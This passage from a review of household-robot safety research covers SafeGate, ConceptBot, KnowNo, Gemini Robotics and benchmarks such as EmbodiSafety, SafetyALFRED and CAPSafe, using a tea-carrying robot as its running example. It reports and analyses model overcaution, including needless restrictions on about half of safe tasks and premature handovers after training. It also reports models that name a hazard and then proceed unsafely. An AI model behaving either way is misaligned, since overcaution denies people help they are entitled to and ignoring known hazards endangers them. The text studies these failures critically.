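
### How well SafeGate did

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 written commands, some safe, some unsafe and some ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier frameworks that check commands against constraints, and with two language models that judged each command from a single prompt.

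| | Safe commands allowed (of 83) | Unsafe commands allowed (of 100) | Ambiguous commands on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 | 28% |
| GPT-4o alone | 43 | 0 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 10 | 0 | 72% |
| SELP | 71 | 26 | cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | cannot ask |

SafeGate itself ran on GPT-4o, so the rise from 43 to 77 safe commands came from the structure around the model rather than a better model. This is good evidence that asking a model twelve narrow questions works better than asking one broad one.

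The last column is less favourable to SafeGate. Obi and colleagues describe an ambiguous command as one where the correct answer is to ask for more information, yet SafeGate asked far less often than GPT-4o did alone. They call this selective, arguing that SafeGate can resolve some ambiguities by reasoning, but they also say its deferral needs further work. The published rates don't separate go-aheads from refusals among the other 72% of ambiguous commands, and that difference matters a great deal.

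The zero in the middle column also calls for caution. If 100 independent commands produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% (the usual 95% confidence limit). The commands were synthetic, and the group that contributed them also wrote the first templates.

In another test with 30 simulated household scenes, SafeGate blocked all 30 commands and RoboGuard let 28 through. SELP allowed all ten commands that lacked a crucial fact, such as "bring the bottle to the person" when nobody has said what is in the bottle. The wording of these commands violates no constraint. But every scene in this test was hazardous, so a robot that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's score. The contracts and the runtime monitor have only qualitative results, from trials with a real robot.

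### ConceptBot: danger ratings for objects and pairs

In *ConceptBot* (Leanza, Moroncelli and colleagues, 2025), the language model rates danger on a scale from 1 to 5. The planner takes each object the camera detects, looks it up in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a knife is a sharp object", and passes the relevant facts to the model. When a task requires a safety assessment, the model rates each object and each pair of objects that might interact. A plastic cup gets a 1 by itself but a 3 together with a microwave oven, and an aluminium tray with the microwave gets a 5.

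The planner asks the model for the next step five times and counts how often each action comes up. It multiplies each action's share of the answers by a feasibility score, which is lower for objects that are dangerous, fragile or hard to grip. Suppose, with invented figures, that three answers propose pouring the tea into a plastic cup and two propose a ceramic mug. The danger ratings give the cup a factor of 0.5 and the mug 0.9, and everything else is equal. The cup scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the mug 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the robot uses the mug. If the cup's factor were 0.7, it would score 0.42 and the robot would use the cup instead.

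A high danger rating therefore lowers an action's score without ruling it out. The ratings also can't raise the score of an option that never appears in the model's answers. If all five answers are the plastic cup, the mug's share is zero and so is its score. This will happen often, because Leanza and colleagues set the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it give nearly the same answer each time. The model's instructions also include the object information, so that information can influence which answers the model gives.

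ConceptBot chose correctly in 76% of trials on eight tasks involving risk, compared with 15% for SayCan, an earlier planner from Google. A choice counted as correct only if it matched the option that three evaluators had picked as the safest and most stable. Without facts from ConceptNet, ConceptBot's score dropped to 58%. Asked to give a boy scissors, it chose safety scissors over ordinary ones. Another task was to pour hot tea into either a plastic cup or a ceramic mug. A version of ConceptBot that interpreted the request but did not analyze the objects succeeded in only 30% of those trials.

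The eight tasks show that identifying a hazard and acting on it are separate steps. In one sorting task, ConceptBot correctly identified transfer paper as a mixture of paper, plastic and wax, then put it in the bin for pure paper because that seemed closer to the request. Eight tasks are too few to draw many conclusions about a household.

### What "4 out of 5" means

Leanza and colleagues define each rating in words. A 3 means an object can cause harm or suffer damage if somebody mishandles it, and a 4 means a significant risk even in normal conditions. These definitions mix how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. They also mix danger to people with damage to the object. A 5 covers anything "highly risky or fragile", so a crystal vase and a bare electric cable could get the same rating.

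A danger rating of 4 is not based on accident counts, and no number of spills would contradict it. An estimate of one spill in 2,000 trips, by contrast, can be tested. If it is right, 20,000 trips should produce about ten spills, and forty would show that the estimate was far too low. A 4 also doesn't mean twice as much danger as a 2, although ConceptBot turns the ratings into factors and multiplies them as if they were measured quantities.

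A developer could calibrate the ratings by recording the model's rating before each trip and the outcome afterward. If 5,000 trips rated 4 led to ten spills, a 4 would correspond to roughly one spill in 500 trips in those homes, at least until somebody changed the model or its instructions. Without such records, it seems safer to have the model propose the missing branch of the bow-tie and take the number for that branch from measurements.

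### Scoring the instruction instead of the danger

"Risk" can also refer to something other than injury. Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, estimate the risk that a robot has misunderstood an instruction. A language model compares the instruction with a map of the home and gives three scores from 0 to 1. Ambiguity (a) is high for "go to the chair" in a home with several chairs. Hallucination (h) is high if the instruction mentions a piano and there isn't one. Semantic conflict (c) is high for a refrigerator in the bedroom when the only refrigerator is in the kitchen. The overall score is

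R = 0.3a + 0.4h + 0.3c

and fixed rules determine the response. The robot rejects the instruction if h is above 0.8 or c is above 0.85, and asks for clarification if a is above 0.4. Otherwise it goes ahead if R is at most 0.3, asks if R is at most 0.7, and rejects anything higher.

The scores have separate limits because a weighted average can hide a serious problem. If the piano is missing and h is 0.9 while the other scores are zero, R is only 0.36, and without the limits the robot would ask about a piano that doesn't exist. But the limits also make the last rule useless, because R for an instruction that has passed all three is at most 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.695, which is below 0.7. Sobczak and colleagues chose the weights by trying them on a small set of examples, and a value like 0.7 doesn't correspond to a particular error rate.

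On 206 instructions for a simulated flat, their system asked for clarification on 88% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 59% for a planner that had the same model and map tools but no scores. It rejected 97% of the contradictory instructions, compared with 87% for that planner. But it hesitated more over valid instructions with several steps, and made the right decision on 72% of those, compared with 79%. The scores changed which mistakes the robot made more than how many, since over all 206 instructions it was right 84% of the time and a simpler language-model planner was right 85% of the time.

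These scores can be low for a very dangerous instruction. "Take the boiling tea to the boy on the rug" is unambiguous if there is one boy, one rug and one cup of tea, so it could score zero on all three and the robot would go ahead. Sobczak and colleagues say their test covers misunderstandings, not physical danger, so a household robot would also need something like SafeGate's matrix.

### Asking for help with a known error rate

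Sobczak and colleagues describe KnowNo, a 2023 system by Ren, Dixit and colleagues that decides when a robot should ask for help by using a statistical method called conformal prediction instead of a guessed threshold. The method turns a model's unreliable confidence into a rule with a known error rate.

Developers first collect situations in which they know the right action. For each one, the model assigns probabilities to several possible actions, and the developers record 1 minus the probability of the right one. A high value means the model gave other actions most of the probability. The developers then choose an acceptable error rate ε and sort the n recorded values from lowest to highest. The value in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number, becomes the threshold q. In operation, the robot keeps every action whose probability is at least 1 − q. If exactly one action is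 left, the robot takes it, and otherwise it asks for help.

With 99 situations and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th value. Suppose this is 0.75, so the robot keeps actions with a probability of at least 25%. The tea robot's model gives 55% to the woman's own cup with a lid, 30% to the beaker and 15% to the cup without a lid. Two actions remain, so the robot asks her which she would like. If the model had given 80% to her own cup, only that action would have remained and the robot would have fetched the cup.

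The method guarantees that the remaining actions include the right one at least 90% of the time, on average. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly off, though the robot then asks more often. The guarantee requires the situations in the home to resemble those the developers collected, so it doesn't cover a robot that was calibrated in homes without children and is then used in a home with a four-year-old.

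An average can also hide a dangerous group of cases. If a child is present in only 5% of situations, the robot could choose wrongly in every one of them and still meet the 90% target. Calibrating separately for situations with a child would help, but it would require collecting more examples. The guarantee also covers only how often the robot chooses what the developers marked as right, not how many of its errors end in a burn.

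Later systems often handle uncertainty differently. Introspective planning (2024) prompts the model to assess its uncertainty and choose between acting and asking. Sobczak and colleagues credit this approach with reducing both unsafe and overcautious behaviour. Their own 2026 system still uses thresholds set by hand, and they list better calibration as future work.

### Safety layers in Gemini Robotics

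*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system that divides the work among two models and lower-level safety systems. A vision-language model talks to the user, plans the task and checks progress, while a second model turns its instructions and the camera images into movements. The first model also reasons about everyday dangers, such as a box that is too heavy to lift or a spill that somebody could slip on. This reasoning can trigger conventional safety systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed. Collision avoidance can stop an arm even if neither model has recognised a hazard, but it can't detect that tea is too hot.

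Gemini Robotics 2 followed in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that its reasoning model is better at noticing people nearby and bringing the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Google DeepMind also released a test of whether the model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the robot resumes only when the space is empty again. If applied strictly, that rule would prevent the tea robot from handing over the cup. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warned that, for earlier models, stopping for people was ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

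The newest release, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out on 10 November 2026 and adds a way for the robot to keep working near people. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) describes a method that reviews the robot's reasoning while it acts so that it can avoid hazards. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that Parada, who heads the robotics work, told reporters that the robot can change its route in real time. Google DeepMind says that the robot safely completed 33% more tasks with obstacles nearby and 43% more with people nearby. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures, and they are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 33% increase could be from 30% to 40% or from 60% to 80%.

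### Choosing between responses

Together these systems offer a wider range of responses than any one of them does alone. For the tea robot, the range looks like this:

| Response | Example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Carry the tea as usual | The boy is at school |
| Add constraints | Use a lid, drive slowly | A known measure makes the hazard small enough |
| Change the plan | Take the mug instead of the plastic cup, go behind the sofa | Another way to do the task is safer |
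| Ask | "Can you hold a full cup?" | One missing fact would settle the choice |
| Refuse | Don't carry boiling water past the boy | No available measure is good enough |
| Recover | Put the cup down out of reach, then replan | Something has already gone wrong |
| Hand over | Call the boy's mother | A person can do it better and has time |

SafeGate can add constraints, ask questions, refuse and halt, but it doesn't look for a safer version of a command it rejects. Obi and colleagues plan to add that next. ConceptBot's strength is changing the plan, as it did with the scissors. The models in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* can detect that a step has failed and propose a way to recover. This works well for a dropped sock, but after a spill the robot would also have to keep the boy away from the puddle.

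The best response also depends on when the robot finds the problem. Asking a question disrupts the task less while the kettle is boiling than when the robot is halfway across the room with a full cup. This is a reason to check for hazards before planning, as SafeGate and the system by Sobczak and colleagues do. Problems that appear later, such as the boy getting up, need a response that works without waiting for an answer. The robot could hold the cup high, back away and put it on a shelf, which would be safer than freezing.

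Systems often refuse by default when in doubt, but refusing has consequences too. If the robot won't bring the tea, the woman may get up and make it herself, pouring from a full kettle with an unsteady hand. SafeGate's matrix covers the dangers that remain after the robot acts, but it leaves out those that follow from doing nothing, which Winfield's consequence engine includes. A designer could fix this by treating "don't bring the tea" as another command and running it through the same twelve cells.

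## How well do current models recognise hazards and deal with them?

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sixteen models could choose the right response to a hazard and carry it out properly. Two of the strongest models then available, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each got slightly more than half of the tasks fully right.

### What EmbodiSafety asks of a model

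The benchmark has 1,092 test tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight images that show a robot partway through a job. The scenes come from homes, workplaces, factories and public places. The model receives a request with the images and chooses one of six responses: proceed, refuse, clarify (ask for a missing fact), constrain (take precautions), recover (fix a failure itself) or escalate (hand over to a person). Refusing is correct only when the goal is harmful, and recovering or escalating is correct only in sequences. Most of the single images appear with several requests, so a model can't do well by judging the image alone.

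The model also has to name the risk and state the robot's next action, and its answer is scored on three checks. Suppose the image shows the boy on the floor and the tea robot holding an open cup. The reference answer is "constrain", with the precautions of fitting the lid and going behind the sofa. A model passes the first check if it chooses "constrain", and the second if it explains that the boy could knock the hot cup. To pass the third, its next action must be workable and its precautions must cover at least half of those in the reference answer. A model fails the second check if it chooses "constrain" because the wheels might scratch the floor. It fails the third if it names the right risk but sends the robot off before fitting the lid. An answer counts as fully right only if it passes every check, although "proceed" answers skip the check on risk.

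### Where the models lose points

| | Right response | ...and right risk | ...and workable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single images** | | | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.6% | 69.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.6% | 67.7% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.8% | 58.2% | 40.8% |
| **Sequences** | | | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.4% | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.9% | 44.1% | 37.0% |

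The top two models are effectively tied on images, since they differ by 0.3 percentage points, or three or four tasks. On sequences, GPT-5.5 scored 60.9%, slightly above its successor.

Opus 5.5 failed 299 of the image tasks at the first check, another 33 at the second and 147 at the third. The second check tests whether the model recognised the risk, but its count can understate how often the model missed hazards because it covers only answers that passed the first check. A model that overlooked a hazard completely would usually choose the wrong response and fail the first check.

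The published error rates allow an estimate of how often this happened. Of Opus 5.5's 299 wrong responses, about 130 were needless restrictions on safe tasks. In only about 38, or one in eight, the model went ahead as if nothing was wrong when it should have intervened. In the remaining 131 or so, it intervened in the wrong way, for instance by refusing when a precaution would have been enough. Some of these interventions may have been reactions to the wrong hazard.

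Opus 5.5's mistakes varied with the response a situation called for. It chose to refuse in 63 of the 79 sequences that called for it, and all 63 answers passed the remaining checks. It chose to constrain in 112 of 162 sequences, named the right risk in 104 and gave a workable answer in 83. Refusing takes little planning, whereas constraining requires the right precaution at the right moment. With recoverable failures, Opus 5.5 had most trouble deciding to attempt a repair. It did so in 55 of 99 cases, and 47 of those answers were fully right. It was good at noticing when a person had to take over (48 of 53 cases) but misidentified the reason in ten of those. The person taking over needs the right reason to know, for example, whether to bring a towel or call an ambulance.

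### Missed hazards and needless caution

Since a robot could avoid most hazards by refusing everything, Cui and colleagues count errors in both directions. These are the rates for single images, with two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family for comparison:

| | Went ahead when it should have intervened | Restricted a safe task | Fully right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.6% | 49.2% | 56.1% |
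| GPT-6 Astra | 6.5% | 41.7% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.2% | 75.4% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.4% | 82.6% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.7% | 1.9% | 37.3% |

The small Qwen model scored higher overall than the large one, although it went ahead with nearly three-quarters of all the image tasks, including 18% of the requests it should have refused. It got most of its points from safe tasks, which make up about a quarter of the image tasks. The large model would have scored higher on a benchmark with fewer safe tasks.

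The mix of tasks matters even more in a home, where most requests are harmless. If 95 out of 100 requests to the tea robot are safe and it makes errors at the same rates as Opus 5.5, it would needlessly restrict about 47 of the safe requests and miss a hazard about once in 430 requests overall. A family that faces so many needless restrictions may well look for a way to switch the checks off, and would then lose the protection they provide.

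The 49.2% includes every response except "proceed", not just refusals, so fitting an unnecessary lid counts the same as refusing to bring the tea. A designer would want separate figures, because a family will put up with many more unnecessary lids than refusals. For sequences, the corresponding rate for Opus 5.5 is 42.1%, but this is based on only 57 safe tasks, so the true rate could be from about 30% to 55%.

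### A small model learns to give up too early

Training can change the trade-off between the two kinds of error. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 40,000 examples in the same format as the test but with none of its scenes. On images, the share of tasks it got fully right rose from 37.3% to 52.2%. It went ahead wrongly in 7.0% of cases, down from 64.7%, but restricted 17.4% of safe tasks, up from 1.9%. Opus 5.5 restricted nearly three times as many safe tasks as the trained model, and its rate of missed interventions was only slightly lower. Part of Qwen's improvement probably came from learning the benchmark's conventions, such as how its designers distinguish clarifying from constraining.

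Training also doubled the model's score on sequences, from 13.1% to 27.4%, but made it worse at handling recoverable failures. It handed 55.6% of these to a person, up from 7.1% before training, and gave a fully right answer to only two of the 99, down from 17. For example, if the lid slipped while the tea robot was still in the kitchen, the robot could put the cup down and press the lid back on, but the trained model would often call the boy's mother instead. The overall score still rose because the model improved so much at refusing, asking questions and recognising when it did need a person.

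It also restricted 71.9% of the safe sequences, up from 47.4%. A possible reason is that only 220 of the 10,073 training sequences showed a situation in which the robot should carry on, so the model had little chance to learn what harmless progress looks like. This can't fully explain the early handovers, because the training set had more recoverable failures than cases that needed a person. Cui and colleagues conclude that developers need to train and test selective handover as a goal in its own right.

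### How far to trust the EmbodiSafety scores

Filming a child near boiling tea would be unethical, so Cui and colleagues used a video generator. GPT-5.6 wrote the scenarios and rejected frames that were blurred or hid an important object, but a robot's own camera will sometimes capture such frames. GPT-5.6 Sol could also work out some of the answers from the wording of the requests alone. It got 50.3% of the image tasks fully right with the images and 32.3% without them.

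Five robotics experts settled the reference answers, with GPT-6 Astra as a second reviewer, although it was also one of the models tested. When three other experts labelled a sample without seeing the references, their majority verdict matched 94.0% of the image labels and 91.7% of the sequence labels, so disagreement about the right response is much too rare to explain a score of 56%. These three experts accepted more than one response for roughly one task in ten, while the benchmark accepts only one per task. For safe images, they accepted an alternative only 4% of the time, so unclear references don't explain the models' caution. However, robotics experts can't know whether this particular woman would mind being asked about her grip.

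GPT-5 judged whether the models had named the right risk and proposed a workable action. It agreed with human judges on about 93% of a sample of 400 answers, and switching to another judge changed the scores of five models by at most 1.5 points. A larger limitation is that no robot carried out the proposed actions, so "workable" means only that an action looked workable on paper.

### Naming a hazard and removing it

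*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can both recognise hazards and deal with them in simulated kitchens. It takes household jobs such as washing a knife or heating a potato and adds one of six hazards: metal in the microwave, a phone in the sink, a burner left on, an open fridge, an open cupboard, or an object on a dirty floor. One copy of the model sees the scene and answers whether it contains a hazard. Another copy receives the job and must choose the next action, which should be to remove the hazard before continuing.

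The question format follows ASIMOV-2.0, a 2025 benchmark by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues that tests whether models perceive physical danger in images, videos and written scenarios. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues wanted to know whether good answers to such questions predict safe behaviour. These are the averages over the six hazards for the best model and for a large open one:

| | Named the hazard when asked | Removed it during the job |
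|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images and written description | 92.5% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images only | 52.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, images and written description | 60.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, images only | 39.5% | 7.3% |

The written description lists the objects and their exact state, which a real robot would have to work out for itself. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from only 100 examples, and its results varied greatly between hazards. Given written descriptions, it turned off every unattended burner but closed only 11.8% of the open cupboards, although it had named the cupboard as a hazard 76.5% of the time.

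The scoring makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. A model has to give the exact corrective action, label its purpose as removing a hazard, and do this before anything else. One that planned to close the cupboard at the end of the job would fail. But strict scoring explains only part of the gap. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues read 162 answers by hand and found that the most common failure was that, during the job, the model ignored a hazard the other copy had named. Often its description of the scene didn't mention the hazard.

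A high recognition rate also means less if the model reports hazards almost everywhere. On steps where nobody had added a hazard, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported one 87.1% of the time with descriptions and 94.2% of the time from images alone. These figures aren't quite comparable with its 92.5% success rate, because a success required the right hazard, whereas any reported hazard counted as a false alarm. A kitchen simulator may also contain real dangers that nobody added on purpose, such as a knife on the worktop. Still, an alarm that goes off on nearly every step would be of little use to a household.

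So the same model was overcautious when asked about hazards and careless when given a job. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues suggest that the job draws the model's attention away from the hazard. They gave the copy doing the job the safety assessment made by the copy asked about hazards. For Qwen 3 VL 32B, with descriptions, this raised the overall share of hazards removed from 19.7% to 32.5%. The model dealt with metal in the microwave far more often (71.1%, up from 0.7%) but turned off burners less often (43.7%, down from 71.2%).

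### More chances to go wrong

Real housework involves many steps and more than one hazard, but early benchmarks were much simpler. EARBench (2024) put one hazard among about four objects and had a language model judge the plans, without measuring whether the robot would finish the task. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes with 96 objects and twelve potential hazards on average, and tasks that need about 22 steps. It describes every scene in text, so it does not test perception.

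The first test asks whether a single action is safe. The answer depends on the objects involved. For example, wiping a burner is safe when it's cold but dangerous when it's hot. Qwen3-32B judged 92.6% of 1,000 such cases correctly. Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2% of the unsafe actions but accepted only 77.3% of the safe ones, another case of excessive caution. The second test asks for a complete plan for one of 243 household tasks, and a simulator checks every step and the final state of the kitchen. Gemini 3 Pro finished at best 78.2% of the tasks safely, and no other model exceeded 64%. Qwen3-32B, which did best on the first test, finished about 31% safely.

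Much of that drop may come from errors accumulating over a plan. Qwen3-32B caught 91.8% of unsafe actions in the first test. If a plan has twelve independent opportunities to go wrong, the model would catch them all about 36% of the time (0.918<sup>12</sup>). That falls within the observed range, as 28% to 51% of its plans were free of hazards, depending on the instructions. The calculation is rough, because a plan can avoid some hazards by using different objects. But it suggests that an error rate that looks low for one action can be unacceptable over an afternoon of housework.

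Gemini 3 Pro's hazardous plans need a different explanation. Given its score of 99.2% on single actions, about 91% of its plans should have been free of hazards, but only 37% were when it received a plain request. That share rose to 85% when Farag and colleagues gave it safety guidelines and examples of careful plans, and had it review its own plan before submitting it. The single-action test had included a reminder about safety that the plain request lacked. Like Gemini 2.5 Pro in the simulated kitchens, Gemini 3 Pro apparently had knowledge that it didn't use unless prompted.

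Reviewing a plan can also make a model too cautious to finish. For GPT-5 mini, the review raised the share of hazard-free plans from 61% to 70% but cut the share of completed tasks from 80% to 61%. The share that were both safe and complete fell from 53% to 48%. Gemini 3 Pro did not have this problem, and most of its remaining unsafe tasks went wrong only at the end, when it left something like a burner on or a fridge open. SafeGate's category for dangers that remain after the robot has finished covers these failures.

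### Moving the power strip before watering the plant

A plan can include the right precaution and still fail because a step is missing. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simulated robot arm and 23 tasks. In one family of tasks, the arm has to water a plant, and if there is a power strip beside the plant, it must move the strip first. The models tested, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are several generations old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment is still useful because it records what happened between recognising the hazard and finishing the task.

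With no power strip and an easy grip on the watering can, each of the five models succeeded in all 100 trials. With the strip present, they watered the plant safely in anywhere from 0 to 73 trials. In one version, GPT-4o mini identified the electrical hazard all 100 times, but 52 of its first plans had the arm put the strip somewhere else without first picking it up. The arm went on to water the plant in 32 of those trials, and all 52 ended unsafely. A program that checks whether the conditions for each action are met would have caught the missing step before the arm moved.

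In another task, the arm had to cut fruit near a person's hand and could ask for help to make the task safe. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2-VL-72B recognised the danger to the person in all 100 trials, but never asked for help and cut the fruit anyway. GPT-4o asked for help in 88 trials and finished safely in 80. But explicit instructions to avoid risk didn't always help GPT-4o. In four selected tasks, they raised the share of trials that ended in a safe state from 66% to 73%, but lowered the share that also achieved the goal from 59% to 21%.

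ResponsibleRobotBench is the only one of these four benchmarks that includes physical robots. Zhang and colleagues trained a Franka arm on 100 real demonstrations per task, and used a model to plan for another arm, a UR5e. Both arms moved a power strip before watering a plant. The strip was disconnected, and the knife used in a separate task was a prop. Zhang and colleagues present these runs as illustrations and take their statistics from the simulator. The runs show that a real arm can follow the right order, but not how often it does. Like the real-robot results from SafeGate and Google DeepMind, they can't be used to estimate how often a current model would burn someone while serving tea.

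### Which step fails most

The strongest current models fail most often at choosing how to respond. This step accounts for 299 of the 479 image tasks that Opus 5.5 got wrong and 149 of its 208 failures on sequences. On images, the second most common failure is turning a correct choice into workable precautions. In the tests with older models, performance drops most after recognition, when the model has to act on a hazard it can name. Both results suggest that decisions and planning are the weak point, but only EmbodiSafety covers models released in the second half of 2026.

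How well models see hazards varies between benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly went ahead on only 1.2% of the EmbodiSafety images that called for intervention, yet it named barely half of the hazards in the SafetyALFRED images. One reason is that a model can avoid wrongly going ahead by flagging everything as dangerous, while SafetyALFRED requires it to name a particular hazard. The images also differ, because EmbodiSafety excludes those in which the important objects are hard to see, and its hazards are usually related to the request. In SafetyALFRED, the hazard may be a phone in a cluttered sink that the robot happens to be using. The tea robot would face both kinds of hazard, with a steaming cup in its hand and a toy car half hidden under the sofa.

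The best scores on the three tests, 56%, 60% and 78%, are not comparable because each measures a different task. The first is for choosing and justifying one response to a picture, the second for giving one exact action with the help of a written description, and the third for completing a whole plan in a text-based world, with safety advice supplied. A slight mishap and a serious injury also count equally as failures in these scores, although Farag and colleagues analyse severity separately. An engineer therefore can't use any of these percentages in a bow-tie diagram as the probability that a barrier will hold. Estimating that probability would require counting failures of the complete robot, with its own camera and arm, in homes like the one where it will work.

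## How can a machine learn what people find acceptable?

The household could learn from a count of failures how often the tea robot scalds someone, but not whether an old woman would rather risk a spill than drink from a toddler's beaker. People seldom write such preferences down, but a robot can learn them from watching what people do, from the corrections and comparisons people give it, from the text and images its model was trained on, or from rules that another program has extracted from data.

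### The mat nobody steps on

Suppose a mat lies between the kitchen and the armchair. Walking across it takes 1 unit of effort and walking around it takes 2, yet everyone the robot watches walks around it. To tell whether they are following a norm, the robot needs a model of what people would do without one.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the maximum-entropy model, which assumes that people usually, but not always, take the better path. The probability of a path is proportional to exp(reward):

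P(path) = e<sup>R(path)</sup> / Z

Here R is the reward, which in this example is minus the effort, and Z is the sum of e<sup>R</sup> over all available paths, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With only two paths,

P(cross) = e<sup>−1</sup> / (e<sup>−1</sup> + e<sup>−2</sup>) = 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.135) = 0.73.

Someone with no reason to avoid the mat would therefore go round it with probability 0.27. The chance that 20 such people all go round is 0.27<sup>20</sup>, or about 4 in a trillion. If the mat is off limits, going round is the only path left, so the probability that all 20 do so is 1.

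The program makes this comparison for many possible constraints. Each one rules out some paths and makes the rest more probable, so the best constraint rules out the most likely paths that nobody took, but no path that somebody took. Without a further limit, the method would forbid every spot where nobody stepped, because that fits the observations perfectly. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one small constraint at a time and stop when the next one barely improves the match between predicted and observed paths. Under this method, the absence of unlikely behaviour is also not evidence of a constraint. For example, people carrying tea from the kitchen to the armchair have no reason to go through the bathroom, so if 20 of them avoid it, that doesn't suggest it is forbidden.

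A test of the program used the paths of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The reward came from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The program correctly placed an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three free squares as covered.

The method doesn't distinguish obstacles from norms, because it counts anything infeasible or prohibited as a constraint. In one of Scobee and Sastry's examples, a car stays below 100 km/h because of the law and below a certain acceleration because of its engine. A robot has to distinguish the two kinds of constraint. If it is low enough to drive under a coffee table, it has no reason to go round the table as people do, but a mat that people walk round might be for prayer, in which case the robot should stay off it too.

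The figure of 4 in a trillion also depends on the assumed costs. If the mat slips underfoot, so that crossing it really costs 6, then 20 people with no norm would all go round it about 70% of the time. The figure also depends on the 20 walks being independent. If 19 guests followed the first one in, the robot has seen only one decision, which had a probability of 0.27.

Real people also break norms. Suppose 19 people go round the mat and the boy runs straight across it. The chance of exactly one crossing in 20 is about 2 in ten billion without a norm, and 38% with a norm that people break 5% of the time. This is still overwhelming evidence for a norm, but Scobee and Sastry's program would reject the norm because it learns only constraints that every demonstration obeys. They list relaxing this requirement as future work.

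Their model is exact only when an action's outcome is certain, which isn't true of carrying a full cup. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend it to uncertain outcomes and estimate both the constraint and how much risk people tolerate. The risk estimate could matter for tea. If the boy's mother always stays a metre away from him when she passes with a hot cup, she may be following a one-metre rule, or she may be leaving a margin around a smaller forbidden zone in case she stumbles.

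### Fifty rules that no model could know in advance

Language models could in principle draw the same inferences without an explicit formula. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented norms, so that a model couldn't rely on remembering them. A newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or other small grid world along with five to nine other characters. It has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and leaving, and must also obey an unstated norm, such as which door to use or what shape the queue should take. Breaking the norm is possible, but a red X then marks the offender for everyone to see.

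These norms are arbitrary, like many human norms. They can still be worth following because, as Robohub's *teaching robots to behave ethically* points out, norms also make behaviour predictable and help people coordinate. For example, if the family expects the robot to come round the left side of the sofa, they will keep that side clear.

The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and revise a written guess about the norm. It then runs new errands using its final guess, with no further chance to learn. A run succeeds only if the newcomer completes the errand without a violation.

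| | Errand done, no violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |

The human figure overstates what an ordinary visitor would achieve, because it takes the best of about four attempts at each norm (50 people each tried two of the 25 norms). Comparing the two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. The model can follow these norms once it knows them, and it fails mostly because it doesn't work them out. Opus 5 has the same weakness, since it completed 95.7% of its goals but often broke a norm while doing so.

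Li and colleagues also found that the models' guesses improved most after a model's own violations, less after somebody else's, and hardly at all after behaviour that nobody punished. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that characters had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without penalty, but kept the guess until it received a red X itself. Every real violation in NormGym brings an immediate penalty, so a single unpunished move should have been enough to refute the guess. Scobee and Sastry's program would not have made this mistake, because it rejects any rule that a demonstration breaks.

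It is tolerable for a robot to learn mainly from its own mistakes when they are minor, such as using the wrong door, but this is a bad way to learn how close to a child it may carry boiling tea. Most participants in the human test reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations, which is how a new carer would learn the habits of a household.

Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same type. Its success rate rose from zero to 13.7% at best, after training on both choosing permitted actions and judging other characters' actions. Even then, it hardly changed its guesses after watching other characters.

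Norms are harder to learn in a real household than in NormGym because they change, people enforce them unevenly, and disapproval rarely comes as a red X. The woman might, for example, drink from the beaker without complaint and then stop asking for tea.

### Asking people directly

People can also tell a robot what they think of its behaviour. Stating the norm is the most direct way, and it more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in NormGym. But people can't always state a norm, and often find it easier to compare two examples.

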